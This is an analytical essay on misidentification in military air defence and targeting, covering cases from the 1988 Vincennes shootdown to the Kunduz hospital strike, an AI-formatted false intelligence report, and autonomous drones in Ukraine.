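The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the ship's recordings with what the crew remembered. The recordings show an aircraft in a civil airway, sending a civil code and climbing steadily. Crew members had reported a military code associated with the F-14 fighter, and in the last minutes at least one called out a decreasing altitude. Shortly before the launch, the system recorded the aircraft at about 12,000 feet and rising, while the crew heard roughly 7,800 feet and descending.

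The military code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, an airport that fighters also used. The operator chooses the range in which he challenges aircraft, and investigators thought he had left it set to the airport after the airliner had flown on.

Investigators found no malfunction that could explain the height reported for the aircraft. They concluded that under stress, crew members who expected an attack had unconsciously distorted what they read. The ship's design made this mistake easier to make because the large displays didn't show height. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing, an operator had to read its height from a small text panel, remember it, and compare it with the next reading.

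Later analysts proposed a different explanation. When the ship's software merged its track of the airliner with another ship's, the airliner's track number changed, and the old number went to a distant US Navy aircraft that was descending. Anyone who typed in the old number would have seen that aircraft's height instead of the airliner's. This would mean the crew read the panel correctly, but the explanation is a reconstruction, and the investigation blamed stress.

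Under either explanation, a better radar would not have helped, because the radar had already measured the height correctly. Better data prevent an error only when missing or false data caused it. This was true of the Tornado, where the British inquiry found that a single encrypted IFF reply would have kept the aircraft from being labelled a missile and fired on. On the Vincennes, the computer held the correct height, but it did not reach the captain. If crews report a reading correctly only half the time, the captain will be misinformed the other half, even with a perfect sensor.

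The comparison also complicates the advice to trust machines less. The Patriot crew accepted a false label from their computer, while the Vincennes crew contradicted a correct record in theirs. Training people to be more sceptical would have helped the Tornado, but it might not have helped the airliner unless the crew had also learned to doubt one another. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged the same aircraft to be no threat.

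### A missed attack and a false alarm

All the cases so far are wrongful shots, but failing to shoot down an attacker also kills people. On 28 January 2024, an attack drone hit Tower 22, a US base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70 people. The next day, US officials said the base had mistaken the attacker for an American drone returning at the same time, as reported in The New York Times' *Mix-Up preceded deadly drone strike in Jordan, U.S. officials say*.

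The Army's later investigation, which The Washington Post (2025) obtained in heavily redacted form, gives a different account. At 5:30 a.m., the watch team was following the American drone as it finished its flight. A minute later, the radar showed an unknown object approaching from the south. The team kept watching the American drone, with the base's powerful camera trained on it, as it landed, and nobody assessed the unknown object. That object was also a drone, and it exploded in the living quarters at 5:35. Members of the team told investigators that they hadn't seen it on their screens, only two objects that they took for birds or thought too far away to matter.

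Officials said someone gave the drone the wrong identity, but according to the investigation it was never given one. Better IFF might prevent the first error, but it would help less when nobody is looking at the drone's symbol. The base's radars also couldn't distinguish drones from other objects, and Army Central, the headquarters responsible for the region, had turned down a request for a radar better at detecting drones.

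It had also refused the base a system that could shoot drones down, which left only electronic equipment for disrupting them. The team could still have ordered everyone to take cover. The rule given earlier for when to fire also works for alarms, with the harm of a false alarm replacing the harm of a wrongful shot. If a missed attack is 1,000 times as bad as waking the base for nothing, the alarm is worth sounding whenever the chance of an attack exceeds about 0.1%. An unknown object flying towards a base that has just been warned of drone attacks would surely meet that threshold. But many birds would meet it too, and soldiers who have to run to the bunkers five times a night will eventually ignore the alarm.

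Investigators blamed the watch team and its leaders, but they also found that the crew was exhausted from 12-hour night shifts and "did not feel fully empowered" to make important decisions. The attackers may have timed the drone to arrive during the landing.

Stanislav Petrov's case is the best-known example of a person rejecting a false warning. On 26 September 1983, he was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when its satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The usual explanation for the error is that the satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

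In interviews years later, he explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that the satellite system was new and he didn't trust it, and that ground radars showed nothing. The last reason was weak at first, since those radars could detect a missile only after it had risen above the horizon, many minutes after launch. He based the first reason on his own idea of what a real attack would look like, which the display didn't match.

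Much like the Vincennes crew, Petrov let his expectations override what his equipment showed, but unlike theirs, his were right. He said he had put the odds that the warning was real at about even. The claim that his decision alone prevented a war is too strong, because much of the story rests on his own recollection and he wasn't the person who would have ordered a Soviet launch. But his report did keep a false warning from reaching the leadership as a real one.

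### The cases side by side

Early on 2 March 2026, local time, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, according to *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East. All six crew members ejected safely, and CENTCOM said Kuwait had acknowledged the incident. The statement doesn't give a cause or describe what anyone saw on a display, so this case can't yet be compared with the others.

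| Case | Fault | What the display showed | Check available | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 655, 1988 | Crew reported the wrong height and IFF code | A climbing aircraft, with its height in a text panel | Comparing two height readings; asking USS Sides | 290 dead |
| Tornado, 2003 | Dead transponder and a very broad definition of a missile | A missile coming at the battery | Waiting; asking headquarters through the radio relay | 2 dead |
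| F/A-18, 2003 | Software misclassified the jet | A ballistic missile | Unclear from the public summaries | 1 dead |
| Flight 17, 2014 | Not established; launcher apparently had no search radar | Probably an unidentified target with height and speed | Civil flight data; a command vehicle | 298 dead |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Launcher misaligned by 105° | An aircraft coming from the direction of Iraq | Height; perhaps a camera; the command post | 176 dead |
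| Tower 22, 2024 | Nobody assessed an unknown object | An unknown object, or "birds" in the crew's account | Turning the camera; ordering people to take cover | 3 dead |
| Petrov, 1983 | Satellites took sunlight for launches | Five missiles | Ground radars, after a delay | Warning rejected |

In most of these cases, a check was available but nobody used it in time. This is partly because investigators start from the disaster and have months to look for anything that could have stopped it, so they nearly always find something. The crews had to identify the useful check beforehand, usually within a minute or two.

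### Why disasters can't give an error rate

This list can't show how often air defences make such mistakes. The 2003 Patriot cases are among the few with published totals, and even there the error rate depends on which total is used. Hawley counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units, two of them against friendly aircraft, so 18% of the engagements were wrong. The Defense Science Board's summary gives 41,000 coalition flights, so the same two mistakes come to about one per 20,000 flights. The Board also estimates that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, and the rate per possible observation is smaller still.

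All of these figures are correct, and they differ so much because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. Suppose the software labels one friendly flight in 5,000 as a missile (an invented rate) and recognises all nine real missiles. It then handles 99.98% of friendly flights correctly, yet produces about eight false missile labels alongside the nine true ones. A pilot would want to know the 99.98% figure, but a crew looking at a missile symbol need to know that nearly half of those labels are wrong.

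Most collections of accidents lack even these totals. A commander needs to know how often a disaster happens when a fault is present, but the collections show only how often the fault was present when a disaster happened. In a hypothetical navy, crews stand 10,000 watches, and IFF fails on 1,000 of them. Five watches end with a friendly aircraft shot down, four of them while IFF is out.

- A study of the five disasters finds an IFF failure in 80% of them.
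- Only 0.4% of the watches with failed IFF ended in a shootdown.
- The risk was still 36 times as high as on watches with working IFF.

Calculating the second and third figures requires a count of the uneventful watches. The Navy hasn't published one for the IFF fault that Gettysburg shared with other ships.

Not knowing how many aircraft a crew let pass can matter a lot even within a single night, as Flight 752 shows. If the launcher was misaligned from about midnight and its radar was on, its crew may have let nine departing airliners pass and fired on the tenth. If the error began at 04:54, they fired on the fifth since then. If Iran is right about the standby period, they fired on the first one they saw take off.

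Errors that people catch in time mostly go unrecorded. The Register quotes an account from a Patriot unit in which a technician from Raytheon, the system's manufacturer, burst through the door shouting "Don't shoot!" and stopped an engagement. Nobody died, so there was no crash to investigate, and the incident is known only as an anecdote. Petrov's decision stayed secret for years. People outside the armed forces cannot tell whether there are ten such rescues for every shootdown or hardly any.

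The record also covers some incidents in more detail than others. When an airliner is shot down, foreign governments, victims' families and journalists with satellite images get involved, while the loss of a military jet may result in only a six-page summary. The Army withheld more than half of its Tower 22 report. Missed attacks tend to be recorded as successful enemy strikes, so they are easy to overlook as examples of display errors.

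To estimate an error rate, an armed force would have to log every false track, dead transponder and wrong label, including those with no consequences, and count the hours of operation without a fault. Air-defence systems already record much of this, as the Vincennes tapes showed, but the published investigations use such recordings only for the few minutes before somebody fired.

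## Investigations of strikes made from video and target files

Air-defence crews often have only a minute or two to decide. People who attack targets on the ground usually have more time, as well as a camera view, a file on the target, or both, but they still make similar mistakes. In 2015, an American aircrew watched a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for 68 minutes before firing on it, and in 2021, drone crews followed an aid worker around Kabul for about eight hours before killing him.

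Three kinds of fault can occur in these cases, and each needs a different remedy. A sensor or data link can fail, which leaves the picture wrong or missing. A stored record can be out of date. People can also misinterpret accurate, current data, as investigators thought the Vincennes crew had.

### Kunduz: a gunship without its data link

In late September 2015 the Taliban captured Kunduz, a city of 300,000 people. US Special Forces and Afghan troops fought their way back in and held the police chief's compound. On the night of 2 October, Afghan special forces planned to seize a nearby building that they said the Taliban controlled. The building belonged to the National Directorate of Security (NDS), the Afghan intelligence service. An American AC-130U, a large propeller aircraft with guns and cameras, flew in to support the ground force. At 2:08 a.m. it began firing on a hospital run by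 the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), or Doctors Without Borders, about 400 metres from the NDS building.

The US military's inquiry, United States Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016), reconstructs the night of the strike from interviews and the aircraft's video and radio recordings. It shows that the hospital had been on the military's no-strike list, a database of protected sites, since October 2014. MSF sent the coordinates again during the fighting, and at least 35 people in the US and NATO commands received them by email.

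The aircrew did not have the hospital's location. They took off 69 minutes early because American troops were under attack, so they left without the usual briefing or any chart of protected sites. At 6:47 p.m. an officer emailed them updated material that included the location, but according to its timestamp the email arrived on 4 October, the day after the attack. The failure of the aircraft's data link at 9:09 p.m. can't fully explain the delay, because the officer had sent the email more than two hours earlier. Nobody confirmed that the crew had received it, and nobody read them the coordinates by radio, which still worked.

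The same link should have carried live video to headquarters. Defense One (2015) reported that, according to the head of Air Force special operations, an antenna "scabbed" onto the aircraft had failed to transmit it. The ground unit also couldn't use a piece of line-of-sight equipment because it was short of batteries. The military blacked out the equipment's name, but it was probably a receiver for the aircraft's video, since investigators noted that the ground force's wording led the crew to think the force could see their video.

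The crew knew the link was down, so the failure wasn't silent in the usual sense, but they didn't know which message they were missing.

### Two answers from the same coordinates

Over Kunduz, the crew believed that someone had fired a missile at them and withdrew to an orbit eight miles out, which made their targeting less accurate, according to Connecticut Public (2015). When they entered the coordinates of the NDS building, the camera pointed at an open field 329 metres west of it. At that range, a sideways pointing error of about one and a half degrees would account for the difference. The camera's image was fine, but it showed the wrong place, much as the misaligned launcher near Tehran showed an airliner in the wrong place. Unlike that launcher's operator, the crew could tell from the image that something was wrong, because an empty field was obviously not the target.

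They searched nearby and found a large complex, which was the hospital, about 300 metres from the field. The distances and bearings in the investigation put the hospital roughly 260 metres away, so it was closer to the false position than the NDS building was.

The navigator described the complex to a joint terminal attack controller (JTAC), a soldier on the ground who directed air strikes by radio, and asked whether it was the right one. The JTAC said yes 15 seconds later. Neither he nor his commander could see either building. They were relying on what Afghan colleagues told them, and they didn't tell the crew so. The crew didn't read out the coordinates of the complex they were looking at. Doing so would have exposed the mistake.

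The crew then reported nine men in the grounds. The JTAC replied immediately that the Taliban controlled the compound and that the nine were therefore hostile, but this judgement was about the NDS building and the men were at a hospital.

When the aircraft moved back over the city, the camera operator entered the original coordinates again. The sensor had recovered, and this time the camera pointed at the NDS building. He told his colleagues that he wanted to be certain they had the right compound before they declared anyone hostile. The navigator acknowledged him and the pilot didn't respond. The navigator then told the JTAC that the coordinates led to an open field, which was true only of the earlier, distant view. The ground force never heard that the same coordinates now led to the NDS building.

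The navigator also asked for a better description of the target and was told it was a compound with an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate on its north side. Outer walls and multiple buildings are common in Afghan cities. The hospital had a covered vehicle entrance on the north, while the NDS building's vehicle gate was on the south. The crew discussed whether the cover counted as an arch, then settled on the hospital. One of them later wrote that they had known "with 100% certainty" that the camera was on the target.

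The gate was real evidence, though it couldn't support that much confidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coordinates lead to the right building 95% of the time when the aircraft is overhead, and that the hospital is the only alternative. Suppose also that a description passed through an interpreter and two Americans gives the correct side for the gate 90% of the time, with errors spread evenly over the other three sides. Then:

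chance that the hospital is the target = (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.033) = 59%

If such descriptions are correct only 75% of the time, the figure is 32%. Either way, the crew's two pieces of evidence contradicted each other, and the sensible response was to find out why.

### The checks that did not stop the attack

The crew kept asking questions, but most of the later ones were about what to shoot and under which rule. The JTAC used non-standard phrases such as "soften the target", and the camera operator complained that the JTAC was being "very vague". When the crew asked whether the target was the T-shaped building, the JTAC confirmed that it was, although he had seen neither compound.

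The ground commander said he ordered the attack because he believed gunfire had pinned down the Afghan convoy near the NDS building. The convoy was about nine kilometres from the building, near the airfield, and nobody was attacking it. Tracking data showed its position, and the aircrew could see it. The United States Forces-Afghanistan investigators thought the commander should have known where it was if he had read the data properly. But they also found his account implausible and concluded that he had wanted to clear the way for the Afghans, so a misread display may not explain the order.

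The crew radioed the target's coordinates to their headquarters one minute before firing. Nobody there acknowledged the message or plotted the position, and the crew didn't wait for a reply. Staff at another headquarters, which oversaw the ground force, thought the Afghans were heading for a prison elsewhere in the city and had a Predator drone watching the prison.

Staff of Doctors Without Borders (MSF) began telephoning at about 2:19 a.m. to say that an aircraft was attacking the hospital. Officers asked the crew for their coordinates, then asked whether their fire was affecting the trauma centre, which the officers thought was south of the target. The crew answered that all their fire was landing on or around the T-shaped building. Neither the officers nor the crew realised that this building was the trauma centre. At 2:33 someone matched the coordinates to the hospital, but the firing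 continued for another few minutes. The aircraft fired 211 rounds over half an hour. Investigators counted at least 30 dead, while MSF later put the number at 42, including 14 of its staff.

U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* attributes the strike to a combination of human errors, "compounded by process and equipment failures". That seems about right. With a working link, the crew might have received the no-strike list during the flight, and somebody at headquarters might have recognised the hospital on video. But the camera operator had the correct building on his screen well before the first shot. People made the mistake by trusting a verbal description over a correct measurement, and the equipment failures removed several chances to catch it.

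Aircraft now carry the no-strike list from take-off, according to U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016). This is a good remedy for a broken link if someone compares the list with the place the guns are aimed at. In a list of unanswered questions, Doctors Without Borders asked how the Afghan description of the target had matched the hospital, and how often Afghan forces had warned the Americans of the error during the attack.

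### Kabul: working cameras and a wrong conclusion

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans, US forces were expecting another attack. Drone crews followed a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city, for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The people watching thought his stops, and the containers he and his colleagues loaded into the car, fitted a bomb plot, but the containers held water. A drone fired a missile at the car in the courtyard of his home, killing ten civilians, seven of them children.

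The military defended the strike for more than two weeks before admitting it was a mistake. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, then reviewed it and blamed errors in carrying out the strike, poor communication and confirmation bias, which is the tendency to treat new evidence as support for what one already believes. This differs from automation bias because no machine had labelled Ahmadi a bomber. The people watching him had several hours of usable video but misinterpreted it.

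Said also found that a child was visible in the footage two minutes before the launch. He thought the child was easy to miss in real time but much easier to see for someone looking for one. That is a fair defence of the individuals, but it also supports his recommendation that strike teams include people whose job is to challenge the team's conclusion.

Even the video of the explosion did not correct the error, because officials at first took a large second blast as proof that the car held explosives. The military later thought a gas cylinder was the more likely cause. Radio traffic during the Kunduz attack likewise included the phrase "large secondaries", meaning further explosions after the shells hit, although the investigators had no specific intelligence that fighters stored weapons there. People who already believe that a target contains a bomb or weapons will tend to see such a blast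 as confirmation.

### What an overhead view cannot establish

The experiments with dark goggles and unreliable aids concerned poor images, but even a perfect image would lack much of what a controller needs to know.

A camera shows shapes and movements, and viewers have to infer a person's identity from them. At Kunduz, one member of the aircrew had watched the hospital's daily activity on an earlier mission without realising that it was a hospital. Watching for longer helps only if a guilty person would behave differently from an innocent one. Bombers and aid workers both drive around a city and load heavy containers into cars. If an action is equally likely for both, seeing it even ten times doesn't change the odds that the suspect is a bomber rather than an aid worker.

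Identifying the people in a building may not be enough to decide whether to strike it. On 30 September, half of the 130 patients in the MSF hospital were Taliban combatants. A camera that could recognise their faces could have correctly shown Taliban fighters in the building without showing that they were patients. The roof had two MSF flags, but no red cross or red crescent that the crew could readily see at night.

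Roofs block both ordinary and infrared cameras. An infrared image shows the temperature of a roof's surface, so the people sleeping beneath it don't appear. To estimate how many are inside, a viewer needs:

people inside now = people inside when filming began + arrivals − departures

Continuous video can show how many people enter and leave a building through the doors in view, but not how many were already inside when the recording began. At Kunduz, the crew saw nine men outside while 105 patients were in the hospital and more than 100 staff and caretakers were sleeping in its basement.

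Seeing no civilians is therefore weak evidence that none are present, for much the same reason that silence from a doubtful IFF set is weak evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that children live in half of the houses like the one on the screen, and that when children do live in a house, there is a 30% chance that one comes into view during ten minutes of filming. After ten minutes without seeing a child, the chance that children live there is still 41%. At night, when children rarely go outside, it would hardly fall below 50%. A commander who takes a viewer's report of "no children seen" to mean "no children present" is mistaking it for a quite different claim.

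Video also doesn't show what happened before filming began. If a drone arrives after a gunfight, the crew may see men running from a building without knowing whether they attacked it or escaped from it. Recordings from other cameras can sometimes fill in the earlier events, and a telephone call to someone at the site may do so faster.

### Minab: a target file that was years out of date

On 28 February 2026, the first day of American and Israeli attacks on Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Iran's ambassador said 150 students died, according to Reuters (2026). Other counts are higher, and nobody outside Iran has been able to verify them.

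The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reports, citing officials and others, that a preliminary US military investigation found the United States responsible for the strike. The school building had once been part of a neighbouring Iranian military base, which American forces were attacking. Officers at CENTCOM created the target coordinates from outdated data that the Defense Intelligence Agency had provided. Two sources gave CNN the same account. The intelligence agency told CNN that the strike was under investigation and referred questions to the Pentagon.

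None of these accounts describes a sensor failure, and a more accurate missile wouldn't have helped if the coordinates were those of a school. The data were out of date, but exactly how out of date is less clear because the published accounts don't give the date of the file. Radar Africa's *US probe finds Tomahawk missile hit Iranian school by mistake*, citing the New York paper, states that the school was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. If the file still described the building as part of the base, as Just Security reports, that description had been wrong for roughly ten years or more.

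The intelligence agency supplied the data and CENTCOM's officers turned them into coordinates, so either could have checked them. Just Security writes that the officers reportedly didn't compare the data with current images or intelligence. A recent image might not have shown that the building was a school, but a new fence between it and the base should have raised the question of whether it was one.

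A more damaging account appeared in July. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software had repeatedly warned users to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If they are right, the software showed that the information was old, as designers often recommend, but the warnings made no difference because users could carry on without answering them. The claim rests on anonymous sources, and in July campaigners were still pressing Washington to publish its findings.

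The number of targets helps explain such a warning but doesn't necessarily excuse it. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel claimed to have hit 4,000 targets in the first four days. If 99.9% of the files behind those strikes had been current, four would still have been out of date. Rechecking each file for an hour would have taken 125 analysts four eight-hour days. But buildings don't move, and the Minab strike came on the first day of the attacks, so analysts could have done at least some of that work beforehand.

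No published finding shows that AI selected the school or produced the false description of it. Hehir, who campaigns for limits on military AI, notes that American officials have confirmed that AI assisted with air strikes in Iran, but she also writes that people have blamed the school strike mainly on human error. The Washington Post (2026) interviewed more than a dozen people, including some familiar with AI's role in the Iran operations, and described the probable cause as an intelligence error about the target. AI software might still have moved the target up a list or shortened the time for checking it. Either would be a serious contribution, but neither has been proven, and an old file passed between offices is enough to explain the strike.

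Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, a legal duty that covers people who work from files as well as those who watch a screen.

### The Chinese ship: an inference in the format of intelligence

AI's role is much clearer in an incident that Lillis and Cohen (2026) of CNN disclosed on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. They write that a report circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. It stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air.

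Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives the steps as CNN's four anonymous sources described them:

1. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the material on board.
3. The analyst used AI again to put the result into the standard format of an intelligence report, then sent it out.
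4. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it, and found the error.

The error was in the interpretation; nothing in this account suggests that a sensor had failed or that the manifest was old. The second use of AI made the error harder to notice. A reader who sees a chatbot's answer in a chat window knows roughly what it is, but the same answer with the headings and wording of an official report looks like the work of analysts who have compared their sources. It can be more persuasive than a bare "hostile" label on a radar display because it appears to give reasons.

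The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the misidentification to the analyst in its summary, while Ynetnews and Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* attribute it to the chatbot. Both can be true, since the analyst chose to circulate the chatbot's conclusion. Banning chatbots from such work would have prevented this error. A rule that every important claim in a report must link to the original intelligence and state whether a person or a program drew the conclusion would also have prevented it, and would cover guesses by human analysts too.

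Some caution is needed about the story. One source called the report "entirely false", but CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, and the Pentagon didn't respond to its questions. The accounts also don't explain what prompted officials to take a second look, which would be the most useful detail for anyone trying to make such checks routine. The system worked, though very late, if this was a standard review before any boarding, but the next false report may go unnoticed if the review happened only because one officer found the wording odd.

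## Field reports on drones that lose their link to the operator

In most of the cases so far, someone could still see the target, or at least a symbol for it, and call off the attack. Jamming can leave a drone's operator unable to do either while the drone is still flying.

A remotely piloted drone needs two radio channels, one to carry video to the controller and one to carry commands back. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies and generally does most harm to the receiver nearest to it. A jammer beside a trench therefore tends to block the commands reaching an approaching drone, while the video may still reach a controller several kilometres away. That controller might see a child run into the picture and be unable to turn the drone aside. A jammer near the controller tends to block the video instead, so the screen shows static while the drone still receives commands. Hills and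 buildings can also block both channels, particularly when the drone dives.

Static is not a silent failure, but what the drone does next depends on how somebody set its software before launch.

| Lost-link setting | What the controller last knew | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the launch point | Where the drone was and whether it was armed | It may lead the enemy to the launch site, or alarm friendly air defences |
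| Loiter until the link comes back | What was below it at the time | The battery runs out over a place nobody chose |
| Crash or land | The ground ahead in the last frame | People may be underneath, and a live warhead may remain |
| Continue to the chosen target | How the target looked in the last frame | Civilians arrive, fighters surrender, or the software follows the wrong object |
| Select a new target | Only the search area and the kinds of object the software attacks | It may attack anything that resembles one of those objects |

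A drone can return or loiter only if it can determine its position, and jammers often block satellite navigation along with the radio link. A drone set to return may therefore drift or crash. Armies seldom publish what an attack drone is set to do when it loses its link. A Russian news item, Рамблер's *Российская «Молния» атаковала цель без пилота*, mentions the Veses-15, a drone that will reportedly be able to keep pursuing its target if it loses the link.

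### How far a drone travels after the last frame

The distance between a drone and the place where the controller last saw it is at most:

distance = speed × (time since the last frame arrived + video delay)

The Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone made of plywood and foam, has a top speed of 80 km/h, or about 22 metres per second, according to *Nga triển khai UAV nhựa xốp dùng AI*, a Vietnamese news report from Báo Hà Tĩnh. If we ignore the delay, the drone can be 220 metres from where it was last seen after ten seconds without video, and 1.3 km away after a minute. If it can turn in any direction, after that minute it could be anywhere in a circle of about 5.6 square kilometres.

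The target's surroundings change too. Suppose the last frame arrives when the drone is 300 metres from a parked truck. It hits the truck 13.5 seconds later, by which time somebody on foot can have walked 19 metres. If passers-by reach the truck at random, once every five minutes on average (an invented rate), then:

chance that someone arrives unseen = 1 − e^(−t/300)

where t is the unseen time in seconds. The chance is about 4% for 13.5 seconds and under 1% if the link fails only 60 metres out. For a drone that flies unseen for ten minutes it is 86%. Finishing an attack without a link and searching for a target without one therefore carry very different risks, although both get called "autonomous".

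### Finishing an attack that a person has chosen

Most of the autonomy used in Ukraine is the less risky kind. The Cipher Brief, an American security publication, reports that full autonomy is rare there and that software is mainly used to guide drones in the last part of an attack, navigate through jamming and avoid collisions. The operator marks an object on the video, and the software keeps it in view and steers the drone towards it without further radio commands.

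In РБК-Україна's *Українські дрони отримали режим "Термінатор"*, Major Danylo Polozhukhno, who serves in a Ukrainian drone unit, said that current drones can lock on to a target and follow it over the last metres while a person gives the final order to strike. If the link then fails, that order is based on the last frame the person saw. The software may also follow the wrong vehicle when two similar ones cross, much as a radar tracker can swap the labels of two aircraft.

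In *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, the journalist Smith recalls that the systems he examined in March could navigate, keep operating under jamming and complete a strike, but still needed a human to choose the target. He thinks the gap between these weapons and fully autonomous ones is narrower than most policymakers admit. This is a fair description of the hardware, since a camera and computer that can follow a truck can probably be reprogrammed to look for one, but the ten-minute calculation suggests that the gap in risk is much wider.

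### The "Terminator" test

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist published a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, that Ukrainian drones had crossed that gap two years earlier. He made the claim at a press event hosted by Ukraine's embassy. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) lists the article because one of the institute's professors commented.

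According to a man quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres towards the front in about ten minutes, then switched to a "Terminator mode" in which software looked for targets and attacked them. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Piloted drones sent to look afterwards found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

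According to the developer, the people running the test deliberately left the drones without a connection. The test is therefore evidence of a decision to do without a controller, not of what a piloted drone does when jamming cuts its link. Some later accounts make it sound like a lost-link incident. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes the drones as "cut off from their communications link", which could mean that an enemy jammed them.

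The evidence for the deaths is weak. Інше ТВ's *Українські дрони з ШІ "Термінатор" пройшли випробування* (2026) reports that Kokhanovskyy wasn't at the test, that he didn't name the unit that ran it, that no recording of the attack exists, and that Ukraine's defence ministry didn't answer questions about it. The people who checked the site inferred that the drones had killed the soldiers. But artillery and piloted drones also kill soldiers near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, where the test reportedly took place, so supporting that inference would require pictures of the same ground from just before the test.

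The ten drones reportedly destroyed "everything", but only about three targets are known. Several drones may have hit the same truck, crashed or found nothing. Some may have hit something that the piloted drones didn't find, which is the most important possibility for anyone worried about civilians.

Some support comes from a second person, Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister. He told The New York Times that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. Fedorov was better placed than most to know, but he may have been referring to the same test, and he had left office by the time the newspaper published his remarks.

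Kyiv has not confirmed any of these reports. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Ukraine officially prohibits AI in the final stage of intercepting a target. According to Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, Kokhanovskyy said this ban was why the technology wasn't used more widely, and that officials were discussing with defence companies whether to relax it. Polozhukhno told New Scientist that his unit doesn't use drones that choose their own targets, but that unit had no part in the test.

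### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and left wreckage that investigators could examine. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of a New York Times investigation published in August, people launched the drone towards a petrol station, and onboard software trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks chose the exact point to hit. The drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The dead were Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii.

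The recovered hardware is the best evidence. Investigators read unencrypted computer modules from this attack and from intact test drones, and found terrain images for navigation and code listing the kinds of object to attack. Nvidia, the American chip company, confirmed from photographs that the modules were its Jetson Orin, a small computer that sells for a few hundred dollars. It could not confirm what the computer was doing in the last seconds of the flight. The same computer can help a piloted drone follow a target that a person has marked.

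The case for full autonomy therefore also depends on the missing radio link. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the Ukrainian side treated the lack of control antennas, together with the computers, as one indication that the drones flew autonomously. An explosion can destroy an antenna, and a drone steered through an optical fibre doesn't need one, though investigators would expect to find its spool of fibre. Ukrainian air-defence officials also said that none of the half-dozen or so drones in the group emitted radio traffic. This claim comes from one side in the war, but it doesn't depend on the condition of the wreckage. Together with the target code, it makes autonomous targeting the most likely explanation.

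Ukrainian officials had warned of such drones a few days earlier. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert who advises the defence minister, wrote that a Molniya with only a camera and a computer had hit a Ukrainian site. Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* reports this as a possible sign of autonomy. Beskrestnov also said that both sides were in the early stages of combat testing systems that choose their own targets. On 3 July he wrote that Russia had begun using autonomous Molniyas widely in the Zaporizhzhia region, which is hard to reconcile with early testing without a count of the drones. Russia's defence ministry had not commented, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh.

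Other reports are less reliable. Realitatea's *Armele invizibile ale Moscovei* identifies the drone's computer as a FlyCore board. Russia may use more than one design, or the drone may carry both boards for different jobs. The article also calls the drone almost impossible to detect or shoot down, but sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026) reports that Ukrainian units destroyed some in late June. The sUAS News article, however, reads like publicity for the company whose interceptors they used.

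Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the Zaporizhzhia attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. According to Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας*, she also pointed out that the technology isn't fully autonomous at every stage of an operation. People had already sent the drone to a petrol station in a city, which was a bigger decision than which tank to hit. The three victims died because the drone hit a building on the way. The software doesn't seem to have mistaken them for a target, and a piloted drone might have hit the same building.

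### What a drone gains and loses without a controller

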